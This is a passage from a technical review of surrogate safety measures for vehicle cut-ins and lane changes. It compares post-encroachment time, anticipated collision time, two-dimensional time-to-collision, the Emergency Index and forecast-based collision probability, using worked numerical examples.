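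Predicting both vehicles' paths removes that limit. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review, defines predictive encroachment time as the smallest difference between the times at which two vehicles are predicted to reach a point where their paths cross. A scaled version multiplies this difference by the sum of the two arrival times, so that crossings further in the future get higher values and count as less critical. If two cars will reach a crossing point after 2.0 and 2.4 seconds, the scaled value is 1.76. If they will reach it after 10 and 10.4 seconds, it is 8.16, although the difference is still 0.4 seconds.

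Mullakkal Babu and colleagues predict PET for lane changes at every time step, assuming constant velocity. In the example, this would give a PET of about 0.36 seconds from the very start. *A Real-time Evaluation Framework for Pedestrian's Potential Risk at Non-Signalized Intersections* (2024) proposes a predicted PET for people crossing the road, on the grounds that earlier studies used PET to analyse past data and not to protect anyone. However, a predicted PET depends on an assumption about future motion.

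Successful evasion hides how bad the situation was. Compare the driver in the example with another who notices the drifting car only as its centre crosses the line, and then brakes as hard as a car can on a dry road:

| | Early braking | Late braking |
|---|---|---|
| Braking starts after | 1 s | 1.75 s |
| Deceleration | 2.5 m/s² | 10 m/s² |
| Gap once the speeds match | 10 m | 10 m |
| PET once the speeds match | 0.4 s | 0.4 s |
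| Lowest lane-bound TTC | 3.8 s | 2.25 s |

Most passengers would barely remember the first encounter, while the second is a near-crash by the usual definition, yet both have the same PET. Even at the encroachment line, they differ by only 0.03 seconds (0.43 against 0.40), less than the 0.1 seconds between video frames at ten frames per second.

Harder evasion can make an encounter look safer. Criticality Metrics notes that violent braking to avoid a crash may produce a high PET, because the car takes time to speed up again before it reaches the conflict area. In the earlier near-crash, the driver of the 20 m/s car swerves back before the lane line, so the two cars never cover the same piece of road. PET is therefore undefined, and the encounter is not counted, as with lane-bound TTC.

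PET also leaves out closing speed, as Mullakkal Babu and colleagues point out. Suppose the ego vehicle reaches the encroachment line at 25 m/s, 0.4 seconds after the other car left it, so PET at the line is 0.4 seconds whatever the other car's speed. If the other car is also doing 25 m/s, it is 10 m ahead and the gap is stable. If it is doing 15 m/s, it is only 6 m ahead and the cars will collide in 0.6 seconds unless one of them changes speed or course.

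To calculate PET, an analyst needs to know when one vehicle leaves a spot on the road and when the other enters it, so both must be tracked through the whole manoeuvre. A camera above the road can do this. A moving car can time its own arrival at a spot that a car in front has just left, but to measure PET between two other vehicles, it must keep both in view. Guo and colleagues, who worked with cars that record only themselves and their surroundings, judged it expensive to reconstruct every vehicle's complete trajectory from such data.

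Even fixed sensors lose vehicles. Salah and colleagues warn that tracking software tends to swap two road users' identities or break a track when they are negotiating who goes first, which is when conflicts occur. A system can therefore score well on ordinary tracking benchmarks and still produce recordings unfit for counting conflicts.

Sources disagree about how much measurement noise affects PET. Salah and colleagues say PET has low sensitivity to trajectory errors, whereas *hia-gat* discards every PET below 0.2 seconds as implausible and attributes such values to sensor noise. Speed explains much of the difference. At 25 m/s, a half-metre position error shifts PET by 0.02 seconds, but at 5 m/s, in a queue or at a junction, it shifts PET by 0.1 seconds. The *hia-gat* recordings have ten frames a second, so the 0.2-second cutoff equals two frames. It removes noise, but also any real encounters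 that close, which would be the most dangerous in the data.

TTC is more sensitive to noise on a motorway because it depends on the difference between two speeds. Venthuruthiyil's doctoral thesis, *Trajectory-Based Proactive Safety Assessment of Road Traffic* (2021), compared speeds from drone video with those from an instrumented car. After careful smoothing, the two still differed by 0.5 m/s on average. An error of that size in the example's closing speed of 5 m/s could put a TTC of 4 seconds anywhere from 3.6 to 4.4 seconds.

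### Can Anticipated Collision Time work in real time?

Guo and colleagues object that earlier two-dimensional measures, including Anticipated Collision Time (ACT), "could not estimate the potential risks instantly." Venthuruthiyil developed ACT in a thesis supervised by Mallikarjuna Chunchu, and the two published it in a journal in 2022.

The idea behind ACT is to replace the gap along the road with the shortest distance between the two vehicles' outlines, in whatever direction that lies. Call this distance $\delta$ and the rate at which it is shrinking $r$. Then

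$$
ACT = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\delta}{r}, & r > 0 \\ \infty, & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
$$

The calculation uses each vehicle's position, speed, acceleration, heading and yaw rate (how fast the vehicle is turning) at one instant. It represents the vehicles as rectangles rotated to their headings. It finds the closest pair of corners, then drops a perpendicular from one vehicle's corner to the other's nearest edge to get $\delta$. The rate $r$ is the sum of the two vehicles' motions along that shortest line, including contributions from acceleration and turning. The formula assumes that $r$ stays constant until the collision.

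At the start of the example, the nearest corners are 20 m apart along the road and 1.7 m apart sideways, so the shortest distance is 20.07 m. The cars approach each other at 5 m/s along the road and 1 m/s sideways, which comes to 5.07 m/s along the line between the corners. ACT is therefore 3.96 seconds, and the true time to impact is 4 seconds. One second later, ACT is 2.98 seconds. Each calculation uses only data from its own instant.

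The formula for ACT does not need a recording. Venthuruthiyil writes ACT as a function of time, and *Association of Crash Potential of Powered Two Wheelers (PTW)* (Venthuruthiyil, Samalla and Chunchu, 2022) lists the same instantaneous quantities as inputs to ACT. Researchers who test warnings on recorded crashes have since computed ACT frame by frame.

The thesis's procedure has a separate difficulty with cut-ins. Before dividing, it checks that the vehicles are on a collision course. It draws a line from the approaching vehicle's nearest corner along its heading, and requires the line to pass between two corners of the other vehicle at its current position. Applied literally to the example, the check fails at first, because the ego vehicle is heading straight down its lane and the drifting car's near side doesn't reach the line until about 1.7 seconds have passed, hardly sooner than the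 lane test would detect it. A program that moves both outlines forward and looks for an overlap would pass the pair from the start, so anyone who reports ACT for cut-ins should say which check they used.

Part of the objection still holds, because the thesis also derives three summary measures from ACT, which need past data. Time-exposed and time-integrated ACT correspond to TET and TIT. Calculating the third, Time of Evasive Action, means finding when ACT fell below a threshold, then searching backwards through the recording for when the driver began to slow down. It shows how early drivers respond, which helps in designing a warning, but a car can't use it to issue one.

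Venthuruthiyil also uses these summaries to show the gain over TTC. For motorcycles and scooters in city traffic, the average time exposed was 7.17 seconds longer with ACT than with TTC. Venthuruthiyil concludes that TTC underestimates the risk, which is plausible for sideways conflicts. But ACT covers more kinds of encounter, so its total would tend to be higher whether or not the extra encounters were dangerous. The later study, based on 4,723 trajectories from video of a 60 m stretch of road in Guwahati, India, gives a better idea of what the extra encounters are, since 83 percent of its conflicts involving motorcycles and scooters were sideswipes.

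ACT also looked like an offline measure for a practical reason: the trajectories in both studies first went through several rounds of repair, including filling in missing points and smoothing each path by reference to neighbouring points. Such smoothing normally uses positions from after each instant as well as before it. Salah and colleagues caution that a live system must do without future samples or accept a delay. A car computing ACT on the road would therefore have noisier accelerations and yaw rates than those in the thesis. Venthuruthiyil lists the effect of data accuracy and the use of ACT in warning systems as questions for later work.

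The objection also fails for the other measures that Guo and colleagues name alongside ACT. The algorithms of Hou and colleagues need no finished record, and Guo and colleagues describe Ward and colleagues' method as one for predicting conflicting trajectories. The objection fully applies to observed PET and Time of Evasive Action. It applies with a qualification to TET, TIT and their ACT counterparts, because a car could keep a running total, but this would only measure how long the car had already been in danger.

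ACT is hard to compute on the road mainly because a car has to estimate the other vehicle's heading, yaw rate, acceleration and outline from its own sensors, at a distance and while both are moving. Guo and colleagues' 2D-TTC needs only positions, velocities and vehicle sizes, so it is easier to compute there, but it does not give a result any sooner.

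## Time-to-collision in two dimensions from current motion

Guo and colleagues designed 2D-TTC so that a car could compute it from its own sensors during a lane change. Like Hayward's measure, it assumes that both vehicles hold their present speed and direction, but it applies this assumption across the road as well as along it. Two cars pointing the same way can then collide only front to rear or side to side. The calculation finds the time to each kind of contact, then checks whether the cars would actually touch.

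### Two times and two checks

Let $s_{lon}$ be the distance between the fronts of the two cars along the road and $s_{lat}$ the sideways distance between their centre lines. The cars close at $\Delta v$ along the road and at $u$ sideways, and both have length $l$ and width $w$.

The follower's front bumper draws level with the leader's rear bumper after $T_{lon} = (s_{lon} - l)/\Delta v$. The sideways distance is then $s_{lat} - u\,T_{lon}$. If its absolute value is less than one car's width, the follower runs into the leader. Otherwise, the follower starts to pass alongside.

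The facing sides of the cars come level after $T_{lat} = (s_{lat} - w)/u$. By then the distance between the fronts is $s_{lon} - \Delta v\,T_{lat}$, and the sides touch only if this is less than one car's length. Together:

$$
TTC_{lon} = \begin{cases} T_{lon}, & s_{lon} > l,\ \Delta v > 0,\ |s_{lat} - u\,T_{lon}| < w \\ \infty, & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
$$

$$
TTC_{lat} = \begin{cases} T_{lat}, & s_{lat} > w,\ u > 0,\ |s_{lon} - \Delta v\,T_{lat}| < l \\ \infty, & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
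$$

$$
TTC_{2D} = \min(TTC_{lon},\ TTC_{lat})
$$

Cars collide only when they overlap in both directions at once, so at most one of the two values is finite unless the cars meet exactly corner to corner. Taking the minimum therefore selects the contact that passed its check, and that contact also determines the type of crash.

In the running example, the other car starts with its rear bumper 20 m ahead and drifts in at 1 m/s, while the ego vehicle closes at 5 m/s. The bumpers come level after 20 / 5 = 4 seconds. The centre lines are then 3.5 − 4 = −0.5 m apart, so the other car has drifted half a metre past the middle of the ego lane and the cars overlap laterally. The sides would come level after 1.7 seconds, but the fronts are still 16.3 m apart then, so there is no sideswipe. When the drift begins, 2D-TTC is 4.0 seconds and predicts a rear-end collision, whereas lane-bound TTC is infinite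 for the next 1.75 seconds.

If the two cars are side by side and both travel at 30 m/s, their closing speed along the road is zero and $TTC_{lon}$ is infinite. 2D-TTC is 1.7 seconds, the time until their sides would touch, and the predicted crash is a sideswipe.

### The absolute values missing from the preprint

The formulas above add absolute value signs to both overlap checks but otherwise match the preprint by Guo and colleagues. Without the signs, a check establishes that the overlap has begun by the time of contact, but not that it is still present.

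Suppose the other car drifts at 1.5 m/s. It clears the far side of the ego vehicle's path after about 3.5 seconds, with 2.3 m still between the bumpers. When the bumpers come level at 4 seconds, the offset between the centre lines is 3.5 − 6 = −2.5 m, and the sides are 0.7 m clear. The printed check is satisfied because −2.5 is less than 1.8, so the formula gives a rear-end collision in 4 seconds that would not happen. With the absolute value, 2.5 exceeds 1.8 and 2D-TTC is infinite.

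| Sideways speed (m/s) | 2D-TTC, corrected | 2D-TTC, as printed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | infinite | 8.5 s, sideswipe |
| 0.35 | 4.9 s, sideswipe | 4.9 s, sideswipe |
| 1.0 | 4.0 s, rear-end | 4.0 s, rear-end |
| 1.5 | infinite | 4.0 s, rear-end |

The false sideswipe at 0.2 m/s arises the same way, since the ego vehicle is long past by 8.5 seconds. It matters little because 8.5 seconds is above any usual threshold.

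Signed positions could cause worse errors. The study's camera gave sideways positions from −7 to 7 m, negative on one side of the car and positive on the other. A slower car that stays in its lane on the negative side has a sideways distance of −3.5 m, which is less than 1.8 m, so the printed check would predict a rear-end collision with every such car. The text around the formula lists the cases correctly, and the researchers' program may well have handled both sides. Anyone programming the measure would need to adapt the printed formula rather than copy it literally.

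The paper came out in *Accident Analysis & Prevention* in 2023. Behera and colleagues cite that version and restate the checks without absolute values. The checks they derive for lorries are also one-sided.

A more general formula avoids the separate checks. The open-source program described in *Two-Dimensional-Time-To-Collision* (Jiao, 2022) measures how far one vehicle's outline must travel along the relative velocity before it touches the other's, then divides by the relative speed. In the example, that is 20.4 m at 5.1 m/s, or 4.0 seconds. The outlines can point in any direction, so the program also works at junctions. It handles a million vehicle pairs in about 7 seconds. For cars that point the same way, it gives the same result as the corrected formula. Some papers use "TTC2D" to mean Jiao's version and others use it to mean Guo's. Jiao's separate program *SSMsOnPlane* includes code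 for Guo's version and for ACT (the shortest distance between the outlines divided by the rate at which that distance shrinks).

### Constant velocity during a real lane change

The running example makes 2D-TTC look better than it would in a real lane change, because the other car moves sideways at full speed from the start. A driver who changes lanes begins with no sideways speed and builds it up. In the example's geometry, 2D-TTC is finite only for sideways speeds between about 0.29 and 1.33 m/s. At 0.2 m/s, there would still be a 0.9 m sideways gap between the cars when the ego vehicle draws level, so 2D-TTC is infinite even though the driver may have begun a manoeuvre that ends in a crash.

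A smoother lane change shows how much time this loses. Suppose the other car moves over one lane width in 6 seconds, with its sideways speed rising to 1.17 m/s halfway and falling back to zero. The speeds along the road and the initial gap are as before, so the cars still collide after 4 seconds.

| Time (s) | Sideways movement so far (m) | Sideways speed (m/s) | Time left before impact (s) | Lane-bound TTC (s) | 2D-TTC (s) | 2D-TTC with constant acceleration (s) |
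|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 3.5 | infinite | infinite | 3.5 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 3 | infinite | infinite | 3 |
| 1.25 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 2.75 | infinite | 3.5 | 2.75 |
| 1.5 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 2.5 | infinite | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.17 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In this lane change, 2D-TTC becomes finite after about 1.1 seconds, when the other car has moved only 12 cm sideways. Its first value is about 4.8 seconds, although the sideswipe is only 2.9 seconds away. The error shrinks quickly, and 2D-TTC is exact from about 1.5 seconds into the manoeuvre. Lane-bound TTC has no value until one second before impact, so 2D-TTC gives almost two seconds more warning.

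The constant-velocity assumption also fails at high sideways speed. A car moving over at a constant 1.5 m/s would clear the ego lane before the ego vehicle reached it, so the corrected 2D-TTC is infinite. But most drivers who move over that fast are changing lanes and will straighten up. If this driver does so abruptly in the middle of the ego lane, after 2.3 seconds, the first finite 2D-TTC is 1.7 seconds. Lane-bound TTC becomes finite earlier, when the car's centre crosses the line, with a value of 2.8 seconds. A designer can compute both measures and use the smaller value to cover cases where either one becomes finite first.

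Jiao warns that assuming constant velocity may work poorly for slow, deliberate interactions. Two drivers edging towards each other in a merge can be on a collision course for several seconds while each expects the other to give way.

### Adding acceleration and turning

The obvious fix is to extrapolate the current acceleration as well as the current speed. In the last column of the table, this gives the right answer after half a second, when the other car has moved one centimetre sideways. Its sideways speed is only 0.08 m/s by then, but it is increasing by 0.3 m/s every second, which is enough to bring the car into the ego vehicle's path over 3.5 seconds.

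Most earlier time-to-collision measures that include acceleration handle only motion along the road. *Second-Order Time to Collision With Non-Static Acceleration* (Nick Zinat Matin, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) describes several that let a leader brake, and one by Ward and colleagues that works in two dimensions but keeps the acceleration pointing in a fixed direction. In a turn, however, the acceleration rotates with the car. The paper's own measure therefore holds constant both the size of the acceleration and its angle to the velocity, as if the driver kept the steering wheel still and the pedal pressure steady. In the paper's tests on simulated and recorded traffic, this gave more accurate collision times than assuming constant velocity, especially when a vehicle was turning.

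Their way of representing vehicles is awkward for cut-ins, though. Each vehicle is a circle, and two vehicles collide when their circles touch. If the circle's diameter is a car's length, 4.8 m, two cars side by side in neighbouring lanes, with their centres 3.5 m apart, would count as having collided. With a diameter of 1.8 m, about a car's width, a follower could overlap the leader by 3 m before the circles touched.

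Holding the acceleration constant also eventually overshoots, because drivers straighten up partway through a lane change. The assumption helps over a second or two, but a car that started with no sideways speed and kept accelerating sideways at 0.6 m/s², the peak in the smooth lane change, would move about 7.5 m in five seconds, which is two lanes instead of one.

### Noise in the sideways speed

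All these calculations multiply the sideways speed by several seconds, which also multiplies any error in that speed. Guo and colleagues estimate the speed from positions recorded ten times a second, so an error of 5 cm in the distance between two successive positions becomes an error of 0.5 m/s. An error of that size can raise the apparent sideways speed of the drifting car in the example from 1 to 1.5 m/s, which changes its 2D-TTC from 4 seconds to infinity. A car that keeps perfectly to its lane but appears to drift at 0.5 m/s gets a 2D-TTC of 4 seconds.

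Position errors affect acceleration more than velocity, because acceleration is calculated by differencing positions twice. With ten records a second, an error of 1 cm in one position produces an error of 2 m/s² in the acceleration, more than three times the largest sideways acceleration in the smooth lane change above. The early detection in the last column of the table therefore depends on heavy smoothing, which delays the signal and offsets part of the gain.

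Guo and colleagues used data from 98 instrumented cars in Ann Arbor, Michigan, whose cameras measured the distance to the lane lines on each side. They found these measurements poor because the lines were faint, broken or hidden by other vehicles, and the quality score was usually below its maximum. They smoothed the distances with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbours, and calculated the ego car's sideways speed from the smoothed distances. The filter removed most of the fluctuation in speed but changed the distances little.

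However, this filter does not make 2D-TTC any steadier. The researchers calculate the other car's sideways speed by taking the rate of change in its position relative to the ego car and adding the ego car's sideways speed. 2D-TTC uses only the difference between the two speeds, so the ego car's speed and its noise cancel out. The smoothing matters for the researchers' model of how drivers evade, which takes the ego car's sideways speed as an input. The noise in 2D-TTC comes from the camera's estimate of the other car's position, and the preprint describes no filter for that.

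Their conflict counts include only cases where 2D-TTC stayed below 5 seconds for more than ten records in a row, or about a second. This protects the counts from isolated errors, which rarely last that long. The rule suits an analyst, but in a live system it would delay the warning by more than half of the 1.75 seconds that 2D-TTC gains over lane-bound TTC in the running example.

With this rule, 743 of the 3,862 lane changes in their data (19 percent) contained at least one conflict. This proportion is weak evidence about cut-ins in particular, because the instrumented cars themselves made the lane changes, and the researchers searched 15 seconds on either side of each one, so some conflicts may have come from ordinary braking behind the vehicle ahead.

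Two other limits come from the sensor. The cars did not measure the size of the vehicles around them, so the researchers assumed every car was 4.8 by 1.6 m. In the side-by-side example, an error of 0.2 m in width moves the predicted impact from 1.7 to 1.9 seconds. The camera's view was also only 28 degrees wide. The near side of a car in the next lane is about 2.6 m from the middle of the ego lane, so the camera cannot see any of that car until it is more than 10 m ahead. These cars therefore could not have computed the 1.7 seconds in the side-by-side example. Guo and colleagues noticed the effect of the narrow view in close cut-ins, where 2D-TTC was already below the threshold when the other car first appeared, and the driver seemed to have reacted before the sensor detected it.

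Xu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *A two-dimensional surrogate safety measure based on fuzzy logic model*, propose a measure that accounts for uncertainty in the sideways movement of neighbouring vehicles. They report that it quantifies crash risk better than other two-dimensional measures.

### Time Advantage

TTC, in any number of dimensions, is finite only when the extrapolated paths end in contact. A car that crosses 2.3 m in front of the ego vehicle's bumper at motorway speed therefore has an infinite corrected 2D-TTC, even though it came very close. PET measures such near misses, but only once the second vehicle reaches the place where the paths cross. Time Advantage is the extrapolated version of PET, the time that would separate the two vehicles at that place if both kept their current velocity. The catalogue entry *Predictive Encroachment Time (PrET)* traces Time Advantage to Hansson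 in 1975 and treats it as the constant-velocity case of predictive encroachment time.

For the car that drifts at 1.5 m/s, the two centres would reach the crossing point after 2.33 and 2.77 seconds, so Time Advantage is 0.44 seconds, which is critical under the usual PET thresholds. For the running example, with a drift of 1 m/s, the times are 3.50 and 3.74 seconds and Time Advantage is 0.24 seconds.

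The place where PET is measured matters when the paths cross at a shallow angle, as they do in a lane change. In the running example, the predicted PET was 0.36 seconds when measured where the other car crosses the lane marking, 50% longer than the earlier value. At a junction, where paths cross at roughly a right angle, there is less room to choose the crossing point.

Time Advantage has a different weakness at junctions. Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration* that it tends to fall to nearly zero in crossing conflicts even when the risk is low. For example, two cars 100 m from a junction may be due to arrive at the same instant, but light braking by either driver would separate them. They therefore left the measure's results out of their main comparison, although they consider it useful for following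 how a single encounter develops.

### The Emergency Index

2D-TTC measures the time left before a collision, but not how much the vehicles' motion must change to avoid it. Cheng and colleagues examine a recorded merge in which a driver slows to let another car go first. Jiao's version of 2D-TTC kept falling as the conflict eased, reached its minimum of 1.64 seconds when the conflict was almost over, and then jumped to infinity. At that minimum, a relative acceleration of just 0.07 m/s² would have kept the cars apart.

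The Emergency Index, from the same group at Tsinghua University, divides the size of the necessary change by the time available. *Emergency Index (EI)*, the code repository by AutoChengh, defines the size as interaction depth, the furthest the two vehicles would push into each other if both kept their velocity and could pass through one another. Seen from one vehicle, the other approaches in a straight line. Let $D$ be the distance by which that line misses the vehicle's centre, and $d_A$ and $d_B$ the distances that the two bodies reach out at right angles to it. Then

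$$
InDepth = d_A + d_B - D
$$

and an optional safety margin can be added. A positive depth means a collision unless someone acts. In the standing example each car reaches out 1.35 m and the centres would miss by 1.43 m, so the depth is 1.27 m.

The original index divides the depth by the time until the centres are closest, which is 4.9 seconds here and gives 0.26 m/s. The cars touch after 4 seconds, so this overstates the time available. *Modified-Emergency Index (MEI)* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses Jiao's 2D-TTC instead, which gives 0.32 m/s. If nobody reacts, the depth stays at 1.27 m while the time to collision falls, and the modified index passes 1 m/s about 1.3 seconds before impact.

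The modified index improves on 2D-TTC most clearly when a car nearly gets across. At a drift of 1.3 m/s, the other car's rear corner is still just in the way after 4 seconds, so 2D-TTC is 4.0 seconds, the same as at 1 m/s. But the depth is only 0.10 m, so either driver could avoid the collision with a tiny correction, and the modified index is 0.02 m/s, compared with 0.32 m/s at the slower drift.

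A test of the modified index used 1,548 conflicts between automated vehicles and other road users at junctions, taken from the Argoverse 2 recordings. In one conflict, an automated vehicle turned right as a pedestrian approached, and ACT fell to 0.60 seconds, among the lowest 1 percent of values in the data. The interaction depth was then 1.4 millimetres, because the vehicle was about to clear the pedestrian's path. In another conflict, a human driver accelerated to take priority and then braked to yield. The index rose and fell with the driver's behaviour, while ACT dropped throughout, from 2.20 to 0.75 seconds.

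These cases illustrate the difference well, but the researchers chose them because the measures disagreed, then judged from the trajectories which measure was right. They acknowledge that the study covers only urban junctions and includes no comparison with accidents. Half of the conflicts peaked above 0.53 m/s and 1 percent above 2.13 m/s, but the distribution could be quite different for motorway cut-ins.

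When one car is directly behind another, the index does not reflect how hard the follower must brake. The relative motion runs along the road, so the depth is measured sideways and equals the full width of a car, 1.8 m, at any closing speed. Of the two earlier cars with a TTC of 4 seconds, one is closing at 10 m/s on a slower leader and the other at 30 m/s on a stationary queue. Both get an index of 0.45 m/s, although the second must brake three times as hard. In effect, the index measures how fast a driver would have to move sideways to avoid the collision, which is useful only if the next lane is free.

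Cheng and colleagues' 2026 measure, evasive acceleration, is open to the same objection. It is the smallest constant relative acceleration, in any direction, that prevents the collision. For both of these cars it is about 0.2 m/s², enough to move 1.8 m sideways in 4 seconds, and it is the same whether or not there is a lane to move into.

Another successor, the *generalized emergency index*, loosens the constant-velocity assumption. It computes the index four times, with each vehicle either going straight or holding its current rate of turn, and combines the results.

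### Articulated lorries

Guo and colleagues assume in their formula that both vehicles point the same way. This causes little error for cars on a motorway. The car in the running example points 2.3 degrees inwards, which puts its rear 0.2 m further out than its front. The rear of a 13 m semitrailer at 3 degrees is 0.7 m further out than its front. The tractor usually points in a different direction from the trailer, so no single heading describes the whole vehicle.

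Behera and colleagues adapted 2D-TTC by first rotating the other vehicle's velocity and dimensions into the ego vehicle's frame of reference, which corrects for a difference in heading. They then treated the lorry as a linked tractor and trailer. The program computes the time until the car and the tractor would collide. It moves the tractor forward in small time steps up to that moment, with the trailer swinging behind it as its wheels allow, and checks at each step whether the trailer has touched the car. The result is the time until the earlier of the two collisions. A variant assumes constant acceleration instead of constant speed.

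They tested both on 30 cut-ins in CARLA, a driving simulator. In each, a lorry with one of three trailer lengths pulled into the path of a car approaching from behind. Half the cut-ins ended in a sideswipe and half in a rear-end collision. For comparison, they applied the older 2D-TTC to the tractor and trailer separately and took the smaller value.

All the measures predicted a collision in every run. The new ones identified 14 of the 15 sideswipes as sideswipes, against 7 for the older formula. The researchers also compared predicted and actual collision times 1.38 seconds before impact, which is the median time that drivers took to respond in an earlier daylight study:

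| Measure | Mean error, sideswipes | Mean error, rear-end collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Lorry version, constant speed | 9.7% | 6.2% |
| Lorry version, constant acceleration | 12.2% | 5.5% |
| Older 2D-TTC, applied to each part | 32.3% | 4.8% |

For sideswipes, the error was about 20 percentage points lower than with the older formula, a relative reduction of more than 60 percent. The paper's summary gives this as a reduction of about 20 percent. The older formula was slightly better for rear-end collisions. Acceleration made little difference, probably because the lane changes were short and the vehicles' speeds changed gently.

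Predictions further ahead were much less steady. Two seconds before a sideswipe with the 13 m trailer, the constant-speed version had a median of 2.11 seconds, close to the true value, but the middle half of the predictions spanned about 3 seconds. In the one sideswipe it misclassified, the lorry moved over late, and two seconds before impact the measure was still at 5 seconds, the highest value the researchers recorded. A measure that assumes current velocity stays constant cannot register a lane change that has hardly begun.

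All 30 runs ended in a crash, so the test could reveal missed or mistimed collisions but not false alarms. A formula that predicted a collision whenever a lorry came near would have done well on detection. The test also could not reveal errors from the one-sided overlap checks, which occur only when the vehicles miss each other. The researchers did not test the heading-corrected formula for ordinary cars separately, but argue that the results for lorries support it implicitly.

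## Risk estimated from forecasts of what other drivers will do

2D-TTC is infinite for a car in the next lane that drifts towards the ego vehicle at only 0.2 m/s, but a driver might still expect that car to cut in. It may be closing on a slow lorry, and the space ahead of the ego vehicle may be its only way round. 2D-TTC misses these clues because it only extrapolates speed and direction. A model trained on thousands of recorded lane changes can use them to estimate how likely the cut-in is.

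### How forecasts become a collision probability

The calculation has five steps:

1. The software collects the recent motion of each neighbouring vehicle, usually over two or three seconds, together with the lanes and the other traffic around it.
2. A forecasting model produces several possible futures for each neighbour, such as keeping its lane, moving left or moving right, and gives each a probability.
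3. The software takes a path for the ego vehicle, either its actual plan or an assumption such as constant speed.
4. It moves both vehicles forward in small time steps and checks at each step whether their outlines overlap.
5. It adds up the probabilities of the futures that contain an overlap, and may weight each by the severity of the crash.

If each future is a single path, the collision probability is

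$$
P = \sum_m w_m h_m
$$

where $w_m$ is the probability of future $m$, and $h_m$ is 1 if the outlines overlap at any step and 0 if they never do.

Suppose the model gives the slowly drifting car a 68 percent chance of staying in its lane, a 30 percent chance of cutting in and a 2 percent chance of moving away. Only the cut-in leads to an overlap, 4 seconds from now, so the collision probability is 0.30.

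The 0.30 is the probability of a collision if the ego vehicle continues at 30 m/s. If it instead plans to brake at 2.5 m/s² after one second, as in the earlier example, the vehicles do not overlap in any predicted future and the probability is zero. The share of such encounters that end in a crash would be far below 30%, because most drivers would brake.

When there are several neighbours, the software has to combine their probabilities. *CoSel* (2026), a method for selecting an automated car's manoeuvres, multiplies the chances of avoiding each one:

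$$
P = 1 - \prod_i (1 - e_i P_i)
$$

Here $P_i$ is the collision probability with object $i$, and $e_i$ is the probability that the object exists, since sensors sometimes report things that are not there. If a second car has a 10 percent chance of cutting in and both cars certainly exist, the total is 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.37. The formula assumes that the neighbours act independently. If both cars were likely to swerve round the same obstacle, they would tend to do it together, and the true total would be nearer 0.30.

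Many models forecast a spread of positions for each future instead of a single path, so the overlap check at each time step gives a probability instead of a yes or no. The two cars in the example overlap when the other car's centre lies inside a rectangle 9.6 m by 3.6 m around the ego vehicle's centre, so the software adds up the forecast probability inside that rectangle.

### Multi-modal forecasts on motorways

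Engineers call a forecast with several distinct futures multi-modal. Wang, Alonso-Mora and Wang (2022), in *Probabilistic Risk Metric for Highway Driving Leveraging Multi-Modal Trajectory Predictions*, built a risk measure from forecasts with three: keep the lane, move left and move right. One neural network estimates the probability of each manoeuvre, and a second forecasts a spread of positions for each. The risk is

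$$
R = \max_t \sum_{m} w_m\, c_m(t)\, s_m(t), \qquad s_m(t) = \tfrac{1}{2} M \beta^2 \Delta V_m(t)^2
$$

where $c_m(t)$ is the probability of overlap at time $t$ in future $m$, and $s_m(t)$ is the severity in joules. $M$ is the ego vehicle's mass, $\beta$ is the other vehicle's share of the combined mass, and $\Delta V_m(t)$ is the forecast speed difference.

For two cars of 1,500 kg closing at 5 m/s, the severity is about 4,700 J, so a 30 percent chance of collision gives a risk of about 1,400 J. The researchers set the alarm threshold at 100 J. At 5 m/s the alarm sounds when the collision probability reaches 2 percent, but at 1 m/s it sounds only when the probability reaches 53 percent. A designer who wants to warn of every likely collision, however gentle, would have to leave severity out of the risk calculation.

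The researchers simulated 400 cut-ins. In each, the other car started 15 m ahead in the next lane and moved over smoothly. The two cars' speeds varied between runs, and they collided in 85 of them. The comparison included lane-bound TTC and the measure's forerunner, from *Probabilistic field approach for motorway driving risk assessment*, which also multiplies collision probability by crash energy. Instead of using a learned forecast, the forerunner assumes that the other car's accelerations follow a normal distribution, usually centred on zero.

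| Measure | Alarm threshold | Crashes missed | Average warning before the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-bound TTC | 3 s | 48 | 1.31 s |
| Forerunner, assumed accelerations | 50 J | 0 | 2.49 s |
| Learned forecasts | 100 J | 0 | 3.43 s |

The gain over lane-bound TTC is large, but the test was easy for the forecasts. The researchers tuned each threshold on the same 400 runs they used for the test, and the other car cut in every time, so a model that always predicted a cut-in would have done just as well.

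In the run they examine closely, the ego vehicle drives at 31 m/s and the other car at 28 m/s. The alarm sounds half a second after the lane change begins, when the other car has moved only 3 cm sideways. For two cars of 1,500 kg, 100 J at that closing speed means a collision probability of about 6 percent. Cars routinely drift more than 3 cm within their lanes, and the simulation cannot show how often that would set off the alarm. The simulated car also held its sideways acceleration constant until it reached the lane line, so 2D-TTC with constant acceleration, which the comparison did not include, would have been exact from the start.

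The researchers also applied the measure to a real cut-in from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. The driver behind braked throughout, but the calculated collision probability was close to zero because the cars would have stayed apart even without braking. To account for the braking, the researchers widened the forecast along the road by a standard deviation of up to 20 m, which represents the risk the driver perceives. With this change, the measure describes drivers' behaviour better but estimates collision probability less accurately.

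Later work has changed different parts of the calculation. *AI2-Active Safety* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) computes a TTC for each forecast path and reports the whole distribution, which keeps the timing information that a severity-weighted total discards. For the slowly drifting car, the result would be a 30 percent chance of a 4-second TTC and a 70 percent chance of an infinite one. *EDRF* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2024) combines multi-modal forecasts with normal distributions and multiplies probability by consequence, as the 2022 measure does.

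Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, refine the severity estimate by covering each vehicle with several overlapping circles and giving each pair of circles its own severity. A front-to-side collision can therefore count as worse than a front-to-rear one. Several small circles follow a car's outline much better than the single circle used in some earlier measures, but they still extend slightly beyond it, so the method overestimates the collision probability.

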